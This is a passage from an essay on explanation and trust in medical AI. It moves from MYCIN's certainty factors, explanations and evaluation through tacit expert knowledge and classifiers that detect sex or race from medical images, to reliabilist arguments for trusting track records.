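The formula can give odd results. Ten rules that each give a support of 0.2 combine to give 0.89, even if they all depend on much the same fact about the patient. In early versions, a single contrary rule could cancel any number of favourable ones. Support of 0.999 minus contrary evidence of 0.8 left 0.199, just below the 0.2 that MYCIN required before it treated anything as known. From about 1977 the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two figures, which gives 0.995 for the same evidence. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of a certainty factor was inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them.

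The numbers are also hard to interpret because most of them mix how likely something is with how bad it would be to miss it. One rule gives extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns because that bacterium is often deadly and resists most common antibiotics. MYCIN's 0.64 therefore does not measure how often its conclusion is right, just as the score of an uncalibrated image classifier does not.

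The exact numbers mattered little. In 1979 William Clancey, a student on the project, and Greg Cooper rounded all the rules' certainty factors to coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases. With steps of 0.2, the recommended drugs stayed the same in every case. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases but the drugs changed in only three. This is partly because one antibiotic often works against many organisms. But it also means the specialists' rough guesses were good enough, and the advice depended mostly on the rules' content.

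### Questioning the program

MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. A 1973 paper by Gorry, who had worked on a kidney-disease program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also impressed them. Gorry argued that experts needed to see the steps in a deduction to correct them. In the group's later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for such a program.

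Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce the session about the blood culture. When MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category. It listed the three conditions of rule 37 that it had already established, the one still open, and the conclusion that would follow if it held. The doctor typed WHY again and moved one step up the chain of reasoning, to rule 3 and the organism's identity.

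The HOW command let a doctor trace a conclusion back through the chain of reasoning. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative, the program cited rule 27, which gave 0.8 to "facultative" and 0.2 to "anaerobic". When the doctor asked about the Gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

A doctor who distrusted the conclusion could therefore check several things. If somebody had misread the stain, the doctor could correct the answer with the CHANGE command, and the program reevaluated the case from the beginning. If rule 27 looked doubtful, the laboratory could grow the organism with and without oxygen. The doctor could also object to rule 37 itself. The specialists could change or delete one rule without drastically affecting the rest, although a programmer usually had to translate their wording into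 LISP.

The specialists revised their rules. An earlier version of rule 37, which Shortliffe prints, required an aerobic organism and didn't mention hospitals. The later wording fits the family better, because its members can grow with or without oxygen.

Doctors could also ask why MYCIN had *not* reached a conclusion. In one of van Melle's examples, a user asks why the program ruled out *Streptococcus*. MYCIN responds that rule 33 could have been used to reach that conclusion, but that the rule requires a round organism and this one was already known not to be round. From an answer like this, the doctor can see which fact would have to change for the conclusion to change.

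### Ten cases of meningitis

An expert system can give clear reasons for bad advice, so the Stanford group also tested the advice. Yu, Fagan and colleagues report a blinded comparison from 1979 in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, making sure to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a more junior specialist, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of every case. The researchers added MYCIN's prescriptions and the treatment the patients had received.

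Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and didn't know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
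| MYCIN | 52 | 65 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 62.5 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5 |
| Mean of five faculty specialists | 44.4 | 55.5 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 | 42.5 |
| Medical student | 24 | 30 |

MYCIN's recommendations also covered every treatable organism that turned out to be responsible. The treatment actually given did too, but the hospital's doctors had often prescribed several drugs where one or none would have been enough.

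These are good results from a small test. MYCIN was only two ratings ahead of the best-rated specialist, and the 80 ratings concern just ten patients. Yu and colleagues report a statistical test showing that the ten prescribers didn't all do equally well, but the student's low score partly explains that result, so it doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the faculty. They name the small number of cases as the main limitation and say that the program still needed testing in a clinic.

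The standard was the judges' opinion, much as CheXNet's was the opinion of other radiologists. The judges sometimes disagreed. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone. The other four wanted a second drug as well until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

The test also did not assess the program's explanations. The judges saw only its prescriptions, so a program that recommended the same drugs without giving reasons would have received the same score.

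### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

While building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students, Clancey found that students who wanted to know why a rule was correct couldn't get an answer. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) explains that MYCIN treated WHY only as a request for the rule it was trying to apply and the goal that the rule served. WHY and HOW therefore showed how the program got from one statement to the next, but this gave doctors a reason to believe the conclusion only if they already accepted the rules.

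Clancey's main example is a MYCIN rule about an antibiotic: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule doesn't include the reason. Tetracycline binds chemically in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, and people don't want black teeth. Someone could go on to ask how the binding works, and then about the chemistry behind it. Clancey thinks most people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, in this case the stained teeth. MYCIN could not explain the rule even that far, because nobody had put those steps into it.

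Clancey sorts the rules by what would justify them:

| Justification | Example | What supports the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A Gram-negative, anaerobic rod may be *Bacteroides* | The known properties of that group of bacteria |
| Cause | If a patient with bacterial meningitis takes steroids, suspect *E. coli* and two other bacteria | Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |
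| World fact | A male patient is not pregnant | Common knowledge |
| Definition | A drug taken by mouth and poorly absorbed was not given adequately | What "adequately" means |

For most of these, he thinks, it is enough to say which kind of rule it is, but the causal rules need more. They usually run from an earlier problem to the disease it helped cause. The steroids rule therefore already goes from cause to effect, as Aristotle thought an explanation should, but it leaves out the connection between them.

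Doctors didn't always know the connection either. Clancey and his colleagues found that physicians asked to justify rules they believed and followed "very often can't explain why they are correct". Others took so long to answer, and were so tentative, that Clancey concluded they hadn't been using the intermediate steps at all. He doesn't think this is a fault, because the steps are much the same from one patient to the next and an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them each time.

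A stated reason may also be false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because the bacteria eat the glucose. Clancey writes that research had discredited this explanation, but that it was still a good way to remember the rule. A student could have diagnosed meningitis correctly while giving a clear, confident and wrong explanation for the low glucose.

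Doctors manage without the causal knowledge most of the time, but Clancey argues that it shows them when to break a rule. A doctor who knows that tetracycline is withheld from children because it stains their teeth can decide to prescribe it anyway when an infection might kill the child. Somebody who knows only the rule can't tell whether breaking it would be a reasonable risk or a disaster.

Another of his cases concerns a fungus that causes meningitis and lives in California's San Joaquin Valley. Doctors would normally suspect it in people who had been there. One year, unusual winds carried the fungus to the San Francisco area and infected people who had not visited the valley. A rule based on travel history would not help diagnose them, but a doctor who knows that people become infected through contact with the fungus could work out that it must have travelled to them.

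### Rules that are easy to misread

Even the steps that MYCIN displayed could mislead. One rule for meningitis lists several conditions, including that the patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic, and concludes that certain bacteria may be responsible. The age condition is there only so that the program doesn't ask whether a small child drinks, but a reader might think it means these bacteria are more likely to infect adults. The order of the questions could also mislead, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order. It might ask about crowded housing before alcohol only because one rule had a lower number.

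Anyone could print out the rules and read each one, but part of the specialists' design was not apparent from the list. To build a successor called NEOMYCIN, Clancey's group spent many hours with the people who had written the rules, working out what the conditions were for.

The program could print a reason for a rule if the rule's author had typed one in. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* includes rule 280, which concerns the fungal infection from the valley. If a patient with fungal meningitis is "black asian indian", has been to an affected area and meets several other conditions, the rule counts as evidence against a different fungus. According to the accompanying note, which cites a 1976 medical article, people with dark skin are more susceptible to the valley infection.

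MYCIN printed this note but didn't use it to decide when the rule should apply. A reader, though, could use it to challenge the rule, by objecting that race is a crude stand-in for whatever makes people susceptible or by checking whether the article supports the claim. A classifier trained on patient records could learn to use race in the same way without anybody noticing.

### Clancey's second thoughts

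Eleven years later, Clancey thought that he had misunderstood what the rules were. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he recalls labelling his printout of them "What Mycin Knows" and thinks a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". The programmers and the experts had built a new model together, making choices that nobody had made before, though the programmers had supposed that they were copying knowledge out of the experts' heads.

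He also stopped thinking of justification as an objective account of why a rule is true. By 1993 he preferred to call it a "design rationale", which should record what was wrong with the previous version of the model, given how people had used it. People can give any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change.

This is only partly convincing. Tetracycline stains growing teeth whatever the program is used for, and a justification that got this wrong would be a bad one. But the rule also depends on judging that stained teeth are bad enough to rule out the drug, and on choosing eight as the age limit. People can reasonably disagree on those points, and knowing what the rule's writers were trying to achieve helps. The MYCIN group had anticipated this problem with certainty factors (CFs). In a 1976 message to the group, Jan Aikins warned that "by defining our CF's at all rigorously,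 we're inviting disagreement" from specialists elsewhere.

Programmers call a system a "glass box" if people can see how it works. Clancey later came to think that this transparency depends on how the system's design fits the practices of the people who use it. Rule 37, for example, is clear to a microbiologist but means nothing to most patients.

### What learned classifiers lost

MYCIN inferred that the organism was facultative before it reached its 0.64. A laboratory can test that claim about the organism without any knowledge of the program. The toy network in the first section also produced an intermediate result, unit A's 2.4, before it reached its score. No laboratory test could show that the 2.4 was wrong, because it isn't a claim about the patient.

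The move to learned classifiers removed this inspectable chain, which was stated in terms that doctors already shared. The move also changed how people could correct mistakes. The specialists could rewrite rule 37 and know what they had changed. Engineers who find that a network misreads certain X-rays can retrain it with more examples. This may fix those cases, but training adjusts a great many weights at once and doesn't identify a mistaken assumption that anyone could remove. Some recent classifiers restore part of the chain by having the network output named findings before its classification.

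MYCIN contained no causal account of how an infection develops, and Clancey points out that its rules did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium. It would therefore be wrong to say that an understanding of disease was lost in the change from expert systems to deep learning.

But an expert system's rules leave users closer to an explanation than an image classifier's weights do. The tetracycline rule names a drug and an age group, which is enough for a doctor to look up the reason or ask a pharmacologist, because the causal knowledge was already in textbooks and known to some doctors. A classifier's weights aren't written in medical language, so users have no terms to look up.

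### Where the rules stopped

MYCIN did not take images as input, so a person had to describe them before it could apply its rules. In the sample consultation, the seventeenth question is whether the patient has an abnormal chest X-ray, and the doctor types NO. Other questions are about whether an organism is a rod or round, which someone had to determine with a microscope. A doctor who wasn't sure could add a certainty from 1 to 10, but the program had no way to check the answer.

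Rules of this kind did poorly on raw images because they were written in terms such as "patch" and "rib", while an X-ray reaches the program as a grid of unlabelled brightness values. A programmer could write a rule about the pixels instead, for instance that a value above 0.8 at a certain point in the lower left lung suggests pneumonia. But if the patient stood slightly to one side, that point would fall on a rib, and with a different exposure the whole lung might exceed 0.8.

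A better rule would mention a white patch, as radiologists do, but the program would then need a rule for what counts as a patch. That rule would have to separate fluid in the lung from the heart, the ribs and the shadow of a breast, in patients of every size and at every exposure, using only patterns of brightness. Backward chaining would have no further rule to apply here, because radiologists can see the patch but generally can't state the criterion they use to recognize it. Training on labelled images avoids the problem because the radiologist only has to supply the label.

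## Recognising a category without being able to state the rule

Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd without being able to say how they do it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used this example in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) to show that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge tacit. People can sometimes communicate part of it. A witness who can't describe a suspect may still choose the right nose and mouth from a police collection of pictures, without being able to say how they matched the pictures to their memory.

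In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi describes a medical student taking a course in the X-ray diagnosis of lung disease. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches, and suspects that the experts are imagining the rest. After some weeks of looking at new cases and listening to the radiologists' comments, the student begins to see the lungs and the signs of disease in them. The student couldn't understand the comments until he could see what they described, but he needed them to learn to see it.

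Some categories may have no rule at all. People use the word "game" without difficulty, but in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein finds no feature that every game shares. Chess has a winner, for example, but a child throwing a ball against a wall doesn't win anything. He finds only overlapping similarities, like those in build, eye colour and gait among relatives, and calls them family resemblances.

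Most diseases, unlike games, can be defined by a rule. Pneumonia, for example, is an inflammation of the lung tissue, usually caused by infection, and laboratory tests can help doctors apply that definition. A classifier's diagnosis can be right or wrong even if no one can state the rule that leads from the pixels to it, as long as something other than the image determines who has the disease. A label such as "lung opacity" is closer to "game", because whether a faint haze counts as an opacity depends largely on what radiologists call one.

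### Knowing how and having a rationale

In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is so. One of his examples is a wit who makes good jokes and notices bad ones but "cannot tell us or himself any recipes for them". Ryle thought skill usually comes first and people extract the rules later, mainly to teach beginners. A boy learning chess recites the rules to himself at first, but he soon follows them without thinking and may even lose the ability to recite them. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (Gillies, 2024) applies a version of Ryle's distinction to neural networks.

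In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) used a similar account of skill to explain why expert systems fell short of human experts. On their account, a beginner at chess follows rules about simple features, such as control of the centre. A more experienced player sees things that depend on the whole position, such as weakness on the king's side, and for a master the right move "just pops into his head". They saw no reason to think the master still applies the old rules unconsciously. Experts who go back to those rules become halting and clumsy, so a program built from the rules is unlikely to do better.

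This explains the trouble with images better than it explains MYCIN, which gave good advice once a doctor had put the patient into words.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus also doubted neural networks, because two networks trained on the same cases can agree on all of them and still differ completely on new ones. The cases don't determine what counts as another case of the same type. They illustrate this with a story, which they call a legend, about an army network that learned to tell woods with hidden tanks from woods without them. It failed on new photographs because all the tank pictures had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one. If the story were true, the network would have generalised well, but to a category that nobody had in mind. They suggest that human experts tend to agree because they have similar brains and similar early teaching. Networks have since done better than Dreyfus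 and Dreyfus expected, but it is still hard to find out which category a particular network has learned from its examples.

Gillies argues that networks produce know-how, since they carry out tasks, such as recognising images and transcribing speech, that count as know-how when people do them. But he thinks they don't generally produce "knowledge with a rationale", meaning knowledge with support beyond the cases it was drawn from. He borrows an example from Leibniz. The Greeks and Romans had always seen day turn to night and back within 24 hours. More observations from the same countries would only have confirmed this rule, but it fails in the Arctic, where the summer sun doesn't set. Astronomy explains why the rule holds in Rome and where it fails. According to Gillies, people can't connect a network's results to wider theory in this way if they can't understand those results, although explanation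 methods and knowledge of the training data may help a little.

A diagnosis can involve both knowing how and knowing that. Although Ryle pointed out that it makes no sense to ask for the grounds of someone's skill at cards, it does make sense to ask for the grounds of the claim that a patient has pneumonia, even if a skill produced the claim. Gillies himself says that a girl who knows how to recognise her Uncle John also knows *that* the man in the armchair is Uncle John. So a doctor who accepts that a classifier has know-how can still ask why anyone should believe its output. Whether accuracy alone is a good enough reason is a further question.

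### What chick sexers look at

Hatcheries want to separate female chicks from males soon after hatching, when the two usually look alike from the outside. Philosophers often cite professional chick sexers as people who can tell the sexes apart without any idea how they do it. In some versions of the story, the sexers believe they use sight when they actually use smell.

In documented practice, a chick sexer gently squeezes the chick, opens the vent under its tail and looks for a small bump. Japanese researchers had described the anatomy by the early 1930s, and Japanese instructors taught the method abroad.

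In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tested how much of the skill they could put into words. With help from a man who had sexed chicks for some fifty years, they settled on a simple contrast in the bump, which is usually convex in males and flat or concave in females. People with no experience judged 18 photographs, including some rare and difficult ones, and got 60.5 per cent right. After brief instructions on where to look and what shape to look for, they got 84 per cent right. They also now found mostly the same pictures difficult as experts did, and the correlation between the two groups rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

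Photographs are easier to study than a struggling chick, and professionals need long practice to sort hundreds of birds an hour with few mistakes. But much of this supposedly inexpressible skill fitted into a few sentences once somebody tried to write it down. When experts can't state a rule, it may only be because nobody has looked for one in the right way.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists can also sort breast X-rays into normal and abnormal after a glimpse too short for a proper search. *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes an experiment by Evans and colleagues in which radiologists and novices briefly saw mammograms of both breasts. Some contained subtle masses or distortions, 10 to 48 millimetres across, of a kind that specialists often miss even with unlimited time.

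Evans and colleagues measured performance with d′, a statistic that is 0 for guessing and rises as the viewer gets better at telling normal images from abnormal ones. The radiologists averaged about 0.7 after a quarter of a second and up to about 1 after two seconds. If half the images are abnormal and the viewer favours neither answer, those figures correspond to about 64 and 69 per cent correct. The novices did no better than chance. In another part of the experiment, the radiologists saw each image for half a second and then clicked on a blank outline to show where the abnormality was, but their clicks were no more accurate than chance. They could tell that something was wrong but not where, so they lacked even a basic part of a reason for their judgement.

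Other researchers dispute the result about location. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* reports that a quarter of a second was enough for breast-screening radiologists to detect and locate a mass. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence* proposes that there may be two kinds of rapid impression, one from a particular lesion and one from the texture of the whole breast. The second kind would explain a finding by Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*. They showed 23 radiologists earlier mammograms from women whose cancer was diagnosed only at a later screening. The radiologists could detect an abnormality at better than chance even when the image contained no visible sign of cancer.

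Radiologists' ability to judge breast cancer risk from a glimpse comes from training. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, untrained people stayed at chance even with unlimited time, while radiologists' impressions were about as good after half a second as after a long look. It may also be possible to put part of this ability into words, since *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* found that measurements of the whole image predict those impressions.

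But the impression is weak and inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists judged the same images on two occasions, seeing each image for half a second each time. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, only 13 of them scored 0.6 or higher for agreement with their own earlier judgements, and agreement between radiologists was 0.31. These experiments show that trained people can respond to a category without identifying a sign of it. Hospitals don't diagnose cancer this way, and the experiments don't show that anyone should.

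### A patient's sex from the back of the eye

Some classifiers recognise categories that no expert knew were visible, whereas those used in radiology usually detect what experts already look for. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from a British research collection and 999 from American diabetes screening. In both groups, the area under the curve for sex was 0.97, which means that in about 97 of every 100 pairs of one man's and one woman's photograph, the man's was ranked as more likely to be male.

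Eye doctors can't tell a man's retina from a woman's without special training. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of retinal photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and asked them to choose the man's. They were right 51.6 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from guessing, and 31 people with no medical training did equally well.

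Poplin and colleagues looked for the cue with heat maps. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They came from separate, smaller networks, so they didn't directly show what the network that scored 0.97 was using. They also showed only where to look, and several groups have since tried to find out what is there.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, trained a network to tell men from women in photographs of the retina, and it was right for 82.9 per cent of them. They then moved a grey square across 120 of the images and recorded how the network's score changed at each position. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in about 80 per cent of these images. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly, they noticed that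 the angle between certain blood vessels tended to differ between men and women. They taught people this cue in an online quiz, with 50 practice images with feedback and 50 test images. The 210 participants averaged 54 per cent on the test, so the angle could account for only a small part of the network's success.

Delavari and colleagues were more systematic. They used 4,746 retinal images to train and test a network, then studied its heat maps and images altered to look more male or more female to it, and drew up 14 hypotheses about measurable differences between the sexes. Nine held up on 100 new images, and five of those also held up on another 400. According to these five, men's retinas had more branches and branching points in their blood vessels, a greater total vessel length and more vessel cover in the upper outer quarter, and were darker around the optic disc.

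These differences are real but small. Men averaged 349 branching points and women 333, with a typical spread of about 55 within each sex. Someone who always chose the eye with more branching points as the man's would be right about 58 per cent of the time. After about 15 minutes of training on the new signs, the ophthalmologists' score on pairs rose to 65.9 per cent. This is not far below the scores of 0.66 and 0.73 that Delavari and colleagues' network achieved on its two test sets, but it is well below 0.97.

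The rest of the cue is still unknown. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) use 42 measurements, including vessel angles, colours and the shape of the optic disc, and reach an area under the curve of about 0.80. They write that the features behind the networks' predictions "remain elusive".

Researchers could check the networks' answers against patients' records without a retinal definition of sex. The results show that the retina carries information about sex, not that anything in the retina makes a person male or female. A test by Dieck and colleagues also ruled out one possible explanation, that the network detects a patchwork in women's retinas. Such a patchwork might arise because most women have two X chromosomes, one of which switches off at random in each cell. The network still classified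 33 of 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome, who have a single X chromosome, as female.

*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs* reports that its network's accuracy fell from 86.5 per cent to 78.6 per cent on images from elsewhere. On those images, it was right for 85.4 per cent of healthy eyes but only 69.4 per cent of eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision.

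### Self-reported race from X-rays

Radiologists generally believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. For Black patients, the area under the curve was between 0.94 and 0.99 on images from the collection a network was trained on, and 0.96 or higher on images from the other two. Networks trained on other kinds of scan also did well, with 0.91 for hand X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

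Gichoya and colleagues then checked whether some known difference between the groups could explain this. They tried to predict race from each of several recorded facts without the image:

| Information used | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses (two collections) | 0.61 and 0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |

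None of these performed nearly as well as the networks. Clipping the brightest parts of the image, to remove information about bone density, hardly changed the result. But the area fell sharply, to 0.75, after training on data in which the groups had equal rates of disease, so disease may account for more of the performance than the table suggests.

Other experiments degraded the images to find out where the information was. A low-pass filter blurs an image by removing fine detail, while a high-pass filter removes the broad areas of light and dark and leaves fine edges and texture. The networks' performance did not drop much until the images had been blurred a good deal. The networks also still performed well on high-pass-filtered images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays.

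Gichoya and colleagues also divided X-rays into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square gave nearly the same performance as the whole image. When they covered the regions that heat maps marked as important, the area under the curve fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. Even images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels gave results better than chance. Whatever the networks use seems to be spread throughout the picture, which makes it hard to identify or remove.

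Race differs from sex or pneumonia as a category because Gichoya and colleagues define it as a social, political and legal construct and use each patient's own answer as the reference standard. No fact about the lungs could therefore show that an answer was wrong. The high scores show that X-rays contain patterns associated with patients' answers, but not that race is a natural division of human anatomy. Those patterns could reflect ancestry, living conditions, medical history or the way a hospital takes its images.

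Recorded facts may also be a poor test of such explanations, since an image can contain more information about someone's build or health than a few database entries. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, and that these predictions held up at other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate, transferred poorly, and seemed to depend on known differences between the groups of patients. This doesn't refute the X-ray results, which did transfer between hospitals, but it is a reason not to assume that the networks have found an unknown bodily mark of race.

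### Patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary photographs also contain predictive patterns that people can't see. Researchers already knew that tiny changes to an image could make a network misclassify it. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that such changes alter features that do predict the label, whereas many had regarded the misclassification as a malfunction.

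They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. Suppose the label y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, because f then tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even after the most damaging change allowed to each image. For example, if a faint texture averages +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, the average of y × f(x) is 0.1. If an invisible change to the pixels can always shift f(x) by 0.3 in the wrong direction, that average falls to −0.2, so the texture is useful but not robustly useful.

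Their main experiment used a collection of small photographs in ten categories:

1. They took a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and picked another category at random, such as "cat".
2. They changed the pixels very slightly until an existing network classified the photograph as a cat.
3. They labelled it "cat", although to a person it was still plainly a dog.
4. They did this for the whole training set and trained a new network on the result.
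5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

To a person, the training images looked mislabelled. Yet the new network classified about 63 per cent of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. It can only have learned from the faint patterns that the changes had added, so those patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

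The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 what these patterns are. They might be real properties of cats that human eyes miss, or artefacts produced by the way networks process images. A lens flare is an artefact because the bright circles in the photograph weren't in the scene. Artefacts can still be informative, since someone who understands lenses can use a flare to work out where the sun was. But a person who took the circles for objects in the sky would make bad predictions as soon as the camera changed.

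Successful prediction within one collection doesn't settle Buckner's question, because the training and test images were taken with the same cameras and selected in the same way. Measuring the pattern by another method gives better evidence. Delavari and colleagues did this by counting branching points in new photographs, so at least that part of the difference between men's and women's retinas is in the eye itself. Nobody has yet done the same for the patterns that reveal race in X-rays.

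### The double-standard argument

If experts can't always explain how they recognise things, it may be unfair to demand more of machines. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli and colleagues, argues that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, partly because these critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should give the kind of reasons that people give each other, and we don't ask judges to describe their neurons. Buckner, in work that Gillies discusses, similarly writes that "Human decision making is also opaque".

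A stronger argument than Zerilli and colleagues' own would do without reasons altogether:

- Experts often can't state the rule by which they recognise a category.
- People reasonably accept experts' verdicts anyway.
- No relevant difference separates a classifier from an expert.
- So people should accept a classifier's verdicts without a stated rule.

Experts can't always state their rules, as the physicians who couldn't justify MYCIN's rules also showed, but they can usually explain part of a judgement. Radiologists can't say what makes a group of pixels look like a distortion, but they can identify the distortion and point to it. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 41-year-old woman whose mammograms two radiologists read independently. One reported nothing. The other noted a subtle distortion in the centre of the right breast, visible from only one of the two standard angles.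 The hospital therefore knew where to examine with ultrasound, and a biopsy there found cancer.

People accept experts' verdicts conditionally. That hospital has two radiologists read every screening mammogram, and it followed up the second reader's suspicion with further tests. A radiologist's half-second impression is the part of their skill that most resembles a classifier's unexplained score, and nobody treats patients based on that impression alone.

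The claim that no relevant difference exists is the weakest part of the argument. A colleague can ask a radiologist whether the distortion might be overlapping tissue, and the radiologist can look again. Radiologists' mistakes also tend to have familiar causes. According to the same review, between 9 and 38 per cent of breast cancers are visible from only one angle, so hospitals know to take extra images when a suspicious area appears in only one view. Networks can make mistakes that no person would. Gillies mentions a network that reclassified a photograph of an elephant as a car after a change to a few pixels that people couldn't see. Such errors do little harm in a translation that somebody checks, but they are more dangerous in a scan, where the doctor may have no obvious way to tell that the answer is absurd.

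Defenders of the argument can reply that human reasons are often invented afterwards. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe people choosing between four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and some justified their choice by citing features found only in the face they had rejected.

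So a radiologist who cites a distortion may not be reporting what prompted the suspicion. The stated reason is still useful because it is also a claim about the patient's breast, which another doctor can check whatever the first one was thinking. In the same way, someone who compared the stockings could have discovered that the chosen pair was no better than the rest. A classifier's score of 0.90 doesn't give a second doctor anything in particular to check.

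The argument refutes the claim that a classifier can't recognise a category unless it follows a rule that people can state. Radiologists, chick sexers and the retinal networks are all counterexamples. But it doesn't follow that a hospital should check a classifier's verdict less strictly than a radiologist's by skipping the second reading and the follow-up test.

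## Track record as a substitute for reasons

People trust thermometers because thermometers have nearly always been right, though few could explain how one works. A hospital could trust an image classifier for the same reason if its scores have agreed well with laboratory tests. The theory behind this kind of trust is reliabilism, whose best-known defender was the American philosopher Alvin Goldman.

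### Goldman's account of justified belief

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman observed that most people would call beliefs unjustified if they came from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, and justified if they came from eyesight, memory or careful reasoning. He proposed that the difference lies in how often each process leads to the truth. On this view, the believer doesn't have to know which process produced the belief or be able to defend it. This fits ordinary cases well. Most people who believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia have forgotten where they learned it, but their belief still seems justified.

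Goldman treated reasoning separately, because even perfect reasoning can lead to false beliefs if it starts from false ones. He required only that reasoning usually produce true beliefs when it starts from true ones, and that the starting beliefs be justified.

Goldman also made an exception for people who ignore good evidence against a belief. Jones remembers his early childhood accurately, but his parents tell him, falsely, that those memories are the product of an illness. He has every reason to trust them but still believes his memories. Although his memory is reliable, Goldman thought his belief unjustified because he should have taken his parents' word into account. Similarly, an excellent classifier wouldn't justify a diagnosis of pneumonia if the doctor had ignored a test result that counted against it.

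### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine relied on track records long before it had classifiers, as the philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until the 1970s, when researchers found that it blocks the production of chemicals called prostaglandins. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades and still aren't sure why it steadies patients' moods. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is patchy, as it often is in medicine, explaining a result can matter less than being able to produce and verify it. He cites Aristotle's observation that people with experience often succeed where people with only a theory fail. London would limit classifiers to the specific tasks they have been tested on.

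Acting on a clear and plausible explanation can also do harm if nobody has tested it. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, however, 63 of the 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo.

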